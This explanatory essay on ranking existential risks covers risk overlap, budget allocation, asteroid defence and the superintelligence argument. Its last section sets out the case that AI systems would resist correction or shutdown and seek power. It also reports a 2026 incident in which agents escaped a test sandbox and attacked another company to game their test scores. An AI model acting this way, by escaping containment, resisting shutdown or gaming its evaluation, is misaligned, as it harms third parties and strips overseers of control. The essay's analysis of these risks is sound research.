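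The average risks in the example are 10% from superintelligence and 3% from pandemics. If the two risks are independent, the total is 12.7%. If pandemics would be fatal only in worlds that superintelligence would destroy anyway, the total is 10%. If the two never coincide, the total is 13%. Eliminating the superintelligence risk would lower the total by 9.7, 7 and 10 percentage points respectively, and eliminating the pandemic risk would lower it by 2.7, 0 and 3. Superintelligence ranks higher under all three assumptions, so ranking these two risks doesn't require measuring their correlation. The order could easily change for two risks of nearly equal size.

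Because survival requires getting through every risk, reducing the largest one has an extra advantage, which Ord describes in an appendix to the book. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested whether people notice this advantage. They asked 2,072 participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks, then compared their choices with the best possible division. Participants responded sensibly to how far spending would reduce each risk, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive.

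Elga illustrates the mathematics with two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it gives humanity a 3.6% chance of surviving both catastrophes rather than 3.2%. The advantage of reducing the larger risk is much smaller when both risks are small. For dangers with survival chances of 90% and 99%, Elga calculates that reducing the larger risk by a small amount does only 10% more good than reducing the smaller one by the same amount. None of Ord's individual estimates exceeds 10%, so on his figures a funder can roughly add up the percentage points and ignore this difference.

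Ord is sceptical of the popular "double catastrophe" argument, in which neither of two disasters would end humanity alone but both together might. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, both will happen only 1 time in 10,000. Such a pair matters much only if one disaster makes the other a good deal more likely. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had found it hard to construct convincing numbers, but that few others had tried and he would like to see the scariest cases they could come up with.

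*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that *The Precipice* treats risks as almost independent, which makes it seem sensible to ask which one is "biggest". This is a fair criticism of the table, where a collapse that required a drought, a war and a pandemic would have to go under one heading or appear under several. The criticism applies less to the contribution formula, which doesn't require a single cause. The drought's contribution depends on how likely the collapse would be without it, and all three events could have high contributions.

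### Catastrophes that change the value of money

Ord's scale leaves out costs, and economists have found that dividing each benefit by its cost is not enough to account for them. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows that a government can choose badly if it judges catastrophes one at a time, even if it estimates every cost and benefit correctly. Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as willingness to pay, the largest share of present and future consumption that society would give up to prevent it.

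In their simplest case, two catastrophes will certainly strike on the same future date, and each will halve consumption. The model assumes that a given loss hurts more the poorer people are. Society would give up to 40% of its consumption to avert one catastrophe if the other remained, but only up to 60%, rather than 80%, to avert both. Averting each one costs 35%, so both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test when considered separately. But welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both (closer to zero is better). Paying for the first project makes people poor enough that paying for the second would reduce their welfare by more than averting the second catastrophe would raise it.

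Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can also fail. Martin and Pindyck construct a case with three catastrophes in which averting the first offers by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, and averting all three would be better still. But the best policy is to avert only the second and third. They also apply the model to seven actual dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* points out that the set worth averting depends in a complicated way on how much society dislikes risk and how patient it is.

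The foundation doesn't need to worry about this, because ordinary cost-benefit reasoning works when projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them, and $10 million is tiny. The result matters for a government, or the world as a whole, deciding how many large dangers to tackle at once.

Martin and Pindyck's model also can't simply replace Ord's, because other dangers have the opposite effect in it. In their model, a second catastrophe usually makes averting the first more valuable, since survivors of the second will be poorer and less able to bear another loss. In Ord's, where both catastrophes would end humanity, the second makes averting the first less valuable, because there may be nobody left to benefit. Nuclear terrorism probably fits Martin and Pindyck's model, and a misaligned superintelligence probably fits Ord's. A disaster such as extreme climate change,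 which would certainly impoverish people and might also contribute to extinction, requires elements of both models.

### Dividing the world's budget

Ord uses what he calls the principle of proportionality to turn the size of each risk into a budget. If a set of risks is equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is the most tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their contributions to total risk. On his estimates, the world would spend three times as much on AI as on engineered pandemics, and one cent on asteroids and comets for every $1,000 on AI.

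The principle follows from the tractability, importance and neglectedness framework if each doubling of a budget removes the same share of the original risk. If R is a risk's contribution to total risk and S is the spending on it, the next dollar increases the budget by a fraction 1/S, so the good it does is proportional to R/S. If R/S were higher for one risk than for another, moving a dollar to that risk would reduce total risk. The best division therefore makes R/S equal for every risk, which means spending in proportion to R. This is why the two invented risks in the first section's example, one ten times as large as the other, became equally good investments at $10 billion and $1 billion a year.

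The rule for small changes still holds when risks overlap. In the worked example, reducing any one of strain, superintelligence or pandemics by 1% of its current level lowers total risk by exactly 1% of that item's contribution, even though the contributions add up to more than the total risk.

The principle describes the ideal budget for the whole world, and Ord thinks that small groups will usually do best by concentrating on a single risk. The foundation should therefore look for the danger whose funding falls furthest below its ideal share, rather than divide its $10 million in the proportions of Ord's table.

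Ord also offers a heuristic for choosing between otherwise similar risks: prioritise those that are soon, sudden and sharp. A risk is soon if it may strike early, sudden if it would unfold too fast for people to respond, and sharp if smaller disasters of the same kind are unlikely to come first as a warning. For instance, pandemics are less sharp than superintelligence might be, because the world has already had many small ones.

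Ord is also wary of how people might use the idea of risk factors. Better education, peace and prosperity all probably lower existential risk, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that people who had cared about neglected dangers might now "do generic work on things that everyone regards as important anyway". A factor can be large and still be a poor use of money if almost everything people do affects it, since one more donor will hardly change it. This counts against climate change and great-power war more than against, say, AI safety, unless the donor can find a neglected part of the larger problem.

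### The red team's objections

A red team, a group of readers looking for a text's weak points, spent seven weeks on Ord's chapter and described its doubts in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* and a longer critique. The group approved of Ord's mathematics and his decision to include risk factors. But it objected that Ord promises to show which risks deserve priority, then leaves out much of what is needed to do so.

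One objection to the principle of proportionality is that it depends on how the returns to spending diminish. Ord credits the principle to Owen Cotton-Barratt, but when the red team traced it to what seemed to be its source, it found a conjecture without a proof. The derivation above proves the principle only for a particular pattern of diminishing returns. If each doubling of spending instead halves the remaining risk, a danger that would be a hundred times as large as another at equal spending should get only ten times the money. Spending is still proportional to the risk that remains after the money is spent, so the principle survives in a modified form. But applying it directly to a table of today's risks can overstate how much money the largest ones should get.

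The red team also found no rule for combining the chapter's heuristics. It imagines one person who puts AI first because its probability is highest and the risk is sharp, and another who puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave survivors more exposed to other dangers. Without a rule, each can choose the heuristic that supports a conclusion they already held, and so can an industry that wants to play down its own risk.

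The best reply is that these considerations are all meant to help estimate one quantity, the reduction in total risk from spending the next dollar, rather than to be scored separately. The formula already counts nuclear war's effect on survivors' exposure to other dangers as part of nuclear war's contribution to total risk. If a risk is soon, sudden or sharp, there is reason to expect little help from other people before it strikes, which makes early work on it more valuable. Both people are therefore arguing about the same quantity, and though they may never agree on its value, they don't need to weigh sharpness against soonness.

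The most serious objection is that Ord never estimates tractability. His principle therefore depends on having no idea which risks are more tractable, and people often do have some idea. The red team points out that scientists understand biological risks fairly well, so the remaining obstacles are mostly engineering and policy, whereas nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Ord's estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, so if equal budgets removed four times as large a share of the pandemic risk as of the AI risk, pandemics would be the better investment. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* suggests that the world should perhaps spend substantially on finding out how tractable risks are where this is unknown, and that where uncertainty is very high, it should put more into resilience, which helps whatever the disaster.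 Both suggestions fit within Ord's scheme, since resilience is a security factor and has a contribution like any other.

Knowing how much a risk or risk factor contributes to total existential risk is useful even when its tractability is unknown, because a project can't remove more risk than its target contributes. By Ord's estimates, a donation that eliminated a tenth of the risk from asteroids and comets would lower total existential risk by 1 in 10,000,000. A donation to AI safety would achieve the same reduction by removing one millionth of the risk from AI.

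## Asteroids: a direct threat with a measurable frequency

Ord estimates the risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000 over the next hundred years, and this figure is better supported by evidence than almost any other in his table. Asteroids are therefore the easiest case for checking Torres's claim that a strained or warring world would cope worse with direct threats. The claim is probably true, and the evidence on asteroids is good enough to set a rough upper limit on how much this effect could matter.

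### Counting craters and counting asteroids

Geologists can count the craters on a surface of known age and work out how often objects of each size have struck it. The Moon is better for this than the Earth, where erosion and oceans hide most of the evidence. But craters give only a long-run average, so they can't show whether anything will hit the Earth in a particular year, such as 2060.

Astronomers find asteroids by photographing the same patch of sky several times through a telescope, picking out the points that move against the stars, and calculating their orbits. To estimate how many they have missed, they can check how many of the asteroids found in a new search were already in the catalogue. If 95 out of 100 were, the catalogue is about 95% complete, before correcting for objects that every search tends to miss because they are dark or in positions that are hard to observe.

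NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) reports that astronomers had found 873 near-Earth asteroids over 1 km across, with about 50 still to find, and 11,343 over 140 metres across, with about 14,000 still to find.

These counts make it possible to turn the impact rate for one size into a rough rate for another. The 1 in 5,000 chance per century that 80,000 Hours gives for a kilometre-wide asteroid means one impact every 500,000 years on average. Divided among about 920 asteroids, that is a 1 in 460 million chance per asteroid per year. If the smaller ones follow similar orbits, each has about the same chance of hitting the Earth, and the rest is multiplication:

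| | Over 140 m | Over 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number | 25,300 | 920 |
| Share found | 45% | 95% |
| Average time between impacts | 18,000 years | 500,000 years |
| Chance that an undiscovered one hits within a century | 1 in 330 | 1 in 90,000 |

Larger asteroids are rarer but far more destructive, because at a given speed and density the energy of an impact grows with the cube of the diameter. A 1 km asteroid carries about 360 times as much energy as a 140-metre one. The object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was only 18 metres wide, and it injured more than 1,000 people. *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) mentions both that object and 2020 LD, an asteroid between 50 and 200 metres wide that passed inside the Moon's orbit in June 2020. Astronomers discovered 2020 LD after it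 had passed, and if it had struck, it would have levelled buildings more than 20 km away.

An impact by a 1 km asteroid would have global effects, partly because dust would block sunlight and ruin harvests, but nobody knows how many people would die. *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (Baum, 2018) argues that because there is so little data, analysts should consider a wide range of human consequences for an asteroid of any given size. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs was about 10 km across, and astronomers are confident that they have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids that big.

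If Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 came entirely from undiscovered asteroids over 1 km, it would imply that such an impact has about a 9% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Even if that chance were 100%, the risk would be only 1 in 90,000, or 9,000 times smaller than Ord's estimate for AI. Comets from the outer solar system would add some risk, since astronomers can't catalogue them until they come close, but they arrive much less often.

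### What finding an asteroid achieves

Surveys have lowered the estimated risk from large asteroids without changing any asteroid's path. Before the surveys, the best estimate for large impacts was the long-run average of 1 in 5,000 per century, because nobody knew where most of the asteroids were going. Astronomers then calculated the orbits of the large asteroids they had found and saw that none would hit the Earth within a century. The remaining risk came from the 50 or so still undiscovered, so the estimate fell to 1 in 90,000.

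Most of that fall reflected new information rather than added protection, because if none of the 873 asteroids was going to hit, people were already safe from them. A survey saves lives only if it finds an asteroid that is on course to hit Earth, and finds it early enough for someone to deflect it or for people to get out of the way. A funder doesn't know in advance whether there is such an asteroid to find, so the search is worth the chance of a collision multiplied by the chance that early detection would prevent it.

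Early discovery helps because the effect of a small push grows with time. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second shifts it by about 300 km after a year and 3,000 km after ten, and orbital motion can magnify the shift. For comparison, the Earth's radius is about 6,400 km.

### The case of 2024 YR4

In late 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. The first observations showed only that on 22 December 2032 it would be somewhere along a very long strip of space that crossed the Earth.

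The probability of an impact is roughly the share of the strip that the Earth covers. Suppose the strip is 1,000,000 km long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the probability is 1.3%. New observations can change this probability even though the asteroid stays on the same course. If they shorten the strip to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.2%. If the next observations shorten it again and the Earth is no longer on it, the probability drops to zero.

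The real figures followed this pattern. The probability passed 1% in January 2025, which obliged NASA to notify the US government and the United Nations. It reached 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen to 0.36% three days later, according to *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor* (2025), a German digest of spaceflight news. By the end of the month it was negligible.

If an impact probability is well calibrated, a recent rise is no reason to expect another. At 3.1%, there is a 3.1% chance that further observations will push the figure up towards certainty and a 96.9% chance that they will push it down towards zero. A government that waits for those observations will usually avoid paying for a mission, but if the asteroid is going to hit, it will have lost time it needed.

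That left a 4.3% chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon. By the spring of 2025 the asteroid was too faint for any telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope, which astronomers used to observe it on 18 and 26 February 2026. NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact and predicted that the asteroid would pass 21,200 km from the Moon's surface. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the new measurement was accurate to an angle of 50 milliarcseconds, compared with 700 for the earlier prediction. The observing team also ruled out a collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

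*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) notes that small asteroids quickly become too faint for ground-based telescopes. Discovering more of them therefore won't settle whether they are dangerous unless someone also funds follow-up observations.

### What the money has bought

The search for large asteroids has been a success. When Congress ordered it in 1998, astronomers knew of about 200 asteroids over 1 km, roughly 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). Since then, they have found more than 13 for every one they think remains undiscovered.

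Progress on finding smaller asteroids is slower. Congress wanted NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020, and NASA is halfway to that goal. Astronomers found about 400 in 2024, and at that rate they would need almost 30 more years to reach it.

NASA's NEO Surveyor is an infrared space telescope that will detect the heat of dark asteroids and search parts of the sky near the Sun that ground-based telescopes have trouble observing. NASA wants it to find two thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years, and aims for 90% within twelve. Engineers are still assembling and testing it, and NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives a launch date of no earlier than September 2027. NASA has formally committed to launching it by June 2028. NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) reports that the spacecraft's sunshade reached the contractor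 ahead of schedule in May 2026.

NASA has also shown that it can move an asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART (the Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that circles a larger one. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and NASA found that the impact cut this by 32 minutes.

This is strong evidence that the method works on asteroids that could destroy a city. The evidence is weaker for asteroids that could threaten civilisation, because an asteroid 1 km across with the same density as Dimorphos would have about 300 times its mass. Despite the successful test, no spacecraft is ready to launch, and space officials acknowledged in February 2026 that humanity had no way to deflect a city-destroying asteroid, according to The Washington Times (2026).

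NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304.2 million for planetary defence in 2026, including $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope. It projects $346.3 million for 2027 but only $81 million for 2028, when the telescope should be finished. Auditors worry that NASA will then have no money for another planetary defence mission. For 2027, a congressional committee has proposed $283.7 million to keep NEO Surveyor on schedule, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

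### What $10 million would achieve

Ord's risk estimate and NASA's cost estimate allow a rough calculation of how cost-effective NEO Surveyor is. The telescope's lifetime cost is $1.6 billion. The calculation assumes that Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 is right and that the telescope's discoveries would let humanity prevent half of that risk. The second assumption is generous, because Ord's figure includes comets and because finding a large asteroid doesn't guarantee that we can deflect it. The calculation leaves out the cost of a deflection mission, which is unlikely to be needed.

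On those assumptions, $1.6 billion of asteroid work reduces existential risk by 1 in 2,000,000, so each $10 million reduces it by 1 in 320 million on average. On Ord's figures, the foundation in the first section could do as much good by spending its $10 million on AI safety if this removed one 32-millionth of the risk from AI. If every impact over 1 km would be an existential catastrophe, the asteroid risk would be 1 in 90,000 and asteroid work would do 11 times as much good. To match that, the AI safety spending would still need to remove only about one 3-millionth of the AI risk.

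Nobody has shown that $10 million of AI safety research achieves even that much, but the bar is very low.

A funder who counts only the 8 billion people alive today would get a different impression. Reducing the risk by 1 in 2,000,000 prevents 4,000 expected deaths, at $400,000 each. Including smaller asteroids, which the telescope is mainly meant to find, would lower the cost per death prevented. If the telescope also halved the 1 in 330 chance of being hit by an undiscovered asteroid over 140 metres, and such an impact would kill a million people on average (an invented number), it would prevent about 1,500 more expected deaths.

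These are averages for a telescope that the US government is already paying for. The foundation might do better to fund something small that NASA has neglected. For example, the auditors found that Pan-STARRS, one of the main observatories searching for asteroids, has two old cameras that need replacing.

### How war and budget cuts would weaken the defence

War can increase the danger from asteroids, even though it can't send more of them towards the Earth. It can make people worse at finding asteroids, warning each other, launching a mission and agreeing on who should launch it, and it can leave survivors less able to recover from an impact.

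Tight budgets have already delayed detection. NASA expected NEO Surveyor to need $174.2 million in 2023, but the project received $90 million. Funding problems pushed the launch back from 2026 to 2028 and raised the total cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. More funding problems may follow. The Space.com article *Deja vu* reports that the White House has again proposed deep cuts to NASA's science budget, this time for 2027, after Congress rejected similar cuts for 2026.

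Yet the delay has only a tiny effect on existential risk. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid over 1 km hits the Earth in any given two years is about 1 in 4.5 million, and most such impacts might not be existential catastrophes. Detection is also the hardest step for a war to undo, because astronomers can predict the paths of most large asteroids decades ahead. A catalogue finished in 2040 would still be useful after a war in 2050.

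Asteroid warnings rely on an international network with more than 70 signatories from about 30 countries. NASA coordinates the network, and NASA's planetary defence office had only one full-time civil servant in May 2025. A small budget cut could do real damage there, which a small donation could repair.

Launching a mission is more vulnerable to war because so few countries can do it. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), a US research organisation, estimates that a deflection campaign would cost about $1 billion per launch and that nearly 190 countries cannot defend themselves. They would depend on a handful of space powers, and a war between those powers could destroy the rockets and factories needed for a mission.

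Getting countries to agree on a response may be the weakest step. Space agencies have a joint group that recommends how to respond to an incoming asteroid, but *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) points out that not every country is a member and that nobody can enforce the recommendations. A deflection attempt that was too weak could also move the point of impact from one country to another, and rival governments would find it hard to trust each other with that decision.

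### When asteroid defence and war interact

A spacecraft like DART may not be enough to deflect the asteroids that matter most to existential risk. *Risk–Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) concludes that if other methods are also available, humanity may need nuclear explosives only for the largest and most imminent collisions. Failure in those cases could threaten civilisation, yet they may require the most politically awkward form of asteroid defence.

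Baum explains in a summary of a later Global Catastrophic Risk Institute paper, *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, that using nuclear explosives in space might violate the Outer Space Treaty and could weaken the taboo against nuclear weapons. He is less worried about the effect on disarmament, because keeping a few warheads for asteroids would interfere with it only once countries had far fewer nuclear weapons than they do today.

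Baum also warns that a military might mistake the explosion of a much smaller asteroid for an attack and retaliate. He counts seven past events that could have caused such a mistake, including an explosion above the Bering Sea in 2018 that released 173 kilotons of energy, more than ten times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. None of the 15 nuclear false alarms in his institute's earlier research involved a real explosion, which would presumably be more convincing.

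Nuclear war started by mistaking an asteroid for an attack could easily be a larger existential risk than asteroid impacts themselves. If such mistakes accounted for even 1% of Ord's 1 in 1,000 risk from nuclear war, that would be 1 in 100,000, ten times his estimate for asteroids and comets. The 1% is made up, but it shows that even a small share would exceed the risk from impacts. A tense world would make this mistake more likely, so Torres is right here that context matters. Astronomers can reduce the danger cheaply by telling military commanders about incoming objects, as Baum recommends.

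Someone could also use deflection technology to steer an asteroid *towards* the Earth. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an EA Forum post on small solar system bodies, quotes Ord's view that "no other existential risk is as well-handled as that of asteroids and comets", but notes that he acknowledges this danger. Many more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so an attacker would have more to choose from than the few already on course to hit. The natural risk is so small that the technology would do more harm than good if it created even a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per century of a successful attack.

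An asteroid attack would be very hard to carry out, though. The attacker would need a suitable asteroid, a powerful space programme and probably years of work in view of other countries' telescopes. A state that wanted to destroy an enemy could do so with missiles within an hour, and Torres's own research suggests that hardly anyone with the means wants to kill everybody. Spacecraft like DART would not be much use as weapons today. The concern would be more serious if moving large asteroids became routine, and it is a reason to fund searches before deflection, since telescopes can't be used to redirect an asteroid.

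### How much a worse world could add

This paragraph considers only Torres's claim that a strained world would fail to stop a natural impact, not accidental war or deliberate attacks. Even if humanity found no more large asteroids, deflected none, and was so fragile that any impact by an asteroid over 1 km across would end civilisation for good, the existential risk from those asteroids would be only 1 in 90,000 over the century, or about 0.001 percentage points. Ord's guess for the contribution of great-power war through every route is more than 1,000 times as large.

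Smaller asteroids could raise that ceiling. There is a 1 in 330 chance that an undiscovered asteroid over 140 metres across will hit Earth within a century. If each such impact had a 1 in 270 chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, the ceiling would double. Physical damage alone seems unlikely to create that much risk, and most of the plausible routes to catastrophe involve war.

Even on these pessimistic assumptions, then, Torres's asteroid example gives the foundation almost no reason to choose climate work.

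## Superintelligence: a direct threat with a disputed probability

Nobody can set an upper limit on the risk from superintelligence the way astronomers can for asteroids. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is the largest in his table and one of the hardest to check, so the case for funding AI safety first depends on an argument with several steps and on how likely informed people think each step is.

### The basic argument

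Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning in five steps:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so its goals may differ from theirs.
2. Whatever its final goal, the system will probably adopt certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal.
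3. A system that can improve its own design may become far more intelligent than people in a short time.
4. When people notice that the system isn't doing what they wanted and try to correct it or shut it down, it will resist.
5. A superintelligence could foresee and defeat their attempts to regain control.

Philosophers call the second step instrumental convergence. The system could cause human extinction without being hostile to people, by taking the resources they need to live.

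The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides a similar argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) building safe ones will be much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people; (5) they will disempower all of humanity; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe.

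Someone who thinks each of the six claims is 80% likely, given the ones before it, will put the chance of catastrophe at about 26%, while someone who thinks each is 50% likely will put it at 1.6%. Moderate disagreement about each claim can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of 17.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many goals, but denies that the system would therefore take power regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that an AI system would cause a catastrophe only if it wanted power so much, and cared so little about the consequences, that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get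 it.

Almost any AI system will be misaligned to some degree. Thorstad points out that a system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned but hardly a threat to civilisation. The known examples of misalignment fall far short of what the argument requires, and many involve very simple systems. For instance, researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

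The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a more alarming case, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already far from the best available, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that most goals lead to power-seeking. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes in random order, the top-ranked outcome will be one of those three 75% of the time, so most goals favour staying on.

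Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" outcome with many harmless ones, such as counting sheep in an imaginary world that the agent can never leave. If there are 30 of these, the same reasoning gives a 91% chance that the agent will choose a harmless one. Either engineers can remove the danger with this trick, or counting possible goals reveals very little about what a trained system will want. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second conclusion, which requires giving up the counting argument.

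This is a good objection to the claim that instrumental convergence proves a catastrophe is coming, but a weaker reason for confidence that one isn't. Thorstad asks for evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would go to catastrophic lengths, whereas Carlsmith claims only that *some* misaligned systems would seek power. If companies build thousands of powerful systems, a single misaligned one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. GPT-4o's answer also shows that it can recognise the right thing to say, but not that it would do it. Ord made this point in *The Precipice Revisited*, where he argued that language models have read so much about human values that the remaining challenge is making them care.

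### What people estimate

The largest set of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences in 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that about 10% replied and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

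One question asked for the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

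AI Impacts also combined the answers to three versions of the question. About half the researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. A funder with no reason to trust one respondent more than another should probably use the mean, because it gives weight to the minority who think the danger is very high.

These answers may not represent the whole field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the averages are too high. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, however, argues that misunderstandings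 about the method have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is.

Wording also affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks in the 2024 round, researchers' median date for full automation was 56 years later.

Selection can produce much larger differences. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the AI Impacts question, which may have raised the figure, but most people who attend such an event are presumably already interested in AI risk.

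Some individual researchers gave higher estimates in 2026. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two much higher figures, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

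| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No end date | 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | About 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
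| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | 3 years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The first three estimates look the same but mean very different things. If Hinton's 10% applied to every decade of the century, the chance of extinction over the century would be 65%, far above Ord's figure for a broader outcome. Williams's estimate can't go into a ranking without a further guess about regulation. If there were a 50% chance that governments and companies did nothing to slow down, and the risk were 10% if they did act, his 70% would become an overall risk of 40%.

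Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The superforecasters' slightly higher estimate counts against the idea that only people inside the field expect AI to do serious harm.

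It is very weak evidence about extinction, though. An event that killed everyone would kill about 160 million times as many people as the survey's threshold of 50 deaths. A forecaster could put the smaller disaster at 70% and extinction at 0.1% without contradiction.

### Why no track record can settle the dispute

Even a century of evidence would do little to show who was right, because nobody would be around to compare the estimates unless humanity survived. If one person puts the risk from AI at 10% over the century and another puts it at 1%, they give survival a 90% and a 99% chance respectively. An observer who began by giving the two views equal credence and then saw humanity survive the century should favour the second view by only 52% to 48%.

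Asteroid researchers avoid this problem by extrapolating from the many small impacts to large ones, which works because the same physics governs both. AI researchers can't assume that weaker systems show how more capable ones will behave, because a system that can outwit its developers may behave quite differently from one that can't.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. No large statistical trial could have settled who was right, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Price concludes that people must often act on rough and contested probabilities, and that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before they take it seriously. As a very crude upper limit on the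 acceptable risk from AI, Price suggests 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

Thorstad therefore wants a strong argument from those who expect a catastrophe, while Price wants one from those who dismiss it. Price's rule is better for deciding which dangers deserve any attention. But it can't rank the risks in Ord's table, because all of them except stellar explosions are above 1 in 10 million. To rank them, a funder needs a best guess at the probability, and doubts like Thorstad's should lower it. They would have to lower Ord's estimate for AI a hundredfold to bring it down to his estimate for the direct risk from climate change.

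AI systems' behaviour in 2026 gives some evidence about individual steps in the argument. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) got out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test calculated their scores so that they could outsmart it.

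This supports the first two steps of the basic argument, because the agents adopted a harmful intermediate goal that nobody had given them. It also weakens the reassurance that Thorstad takes from GPT-4o's polite refusal. Ord took some comfort in the fact that language models are not inherently agents, so the classic scenario didn't directly apply to them. But he expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of them, and people have since done so.

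The incident is much weaker evidence for the later steps. Agents that want a better score in a test don't necessarily want lasting power, and the investigation found no evidence that they would have accepted the disempowerment of humanity to get a better score. The incident also can't be turned into a probability of extinction, because nobody knows how many such attacks to expect for each catastrophe, or whether they would ever lead to one.

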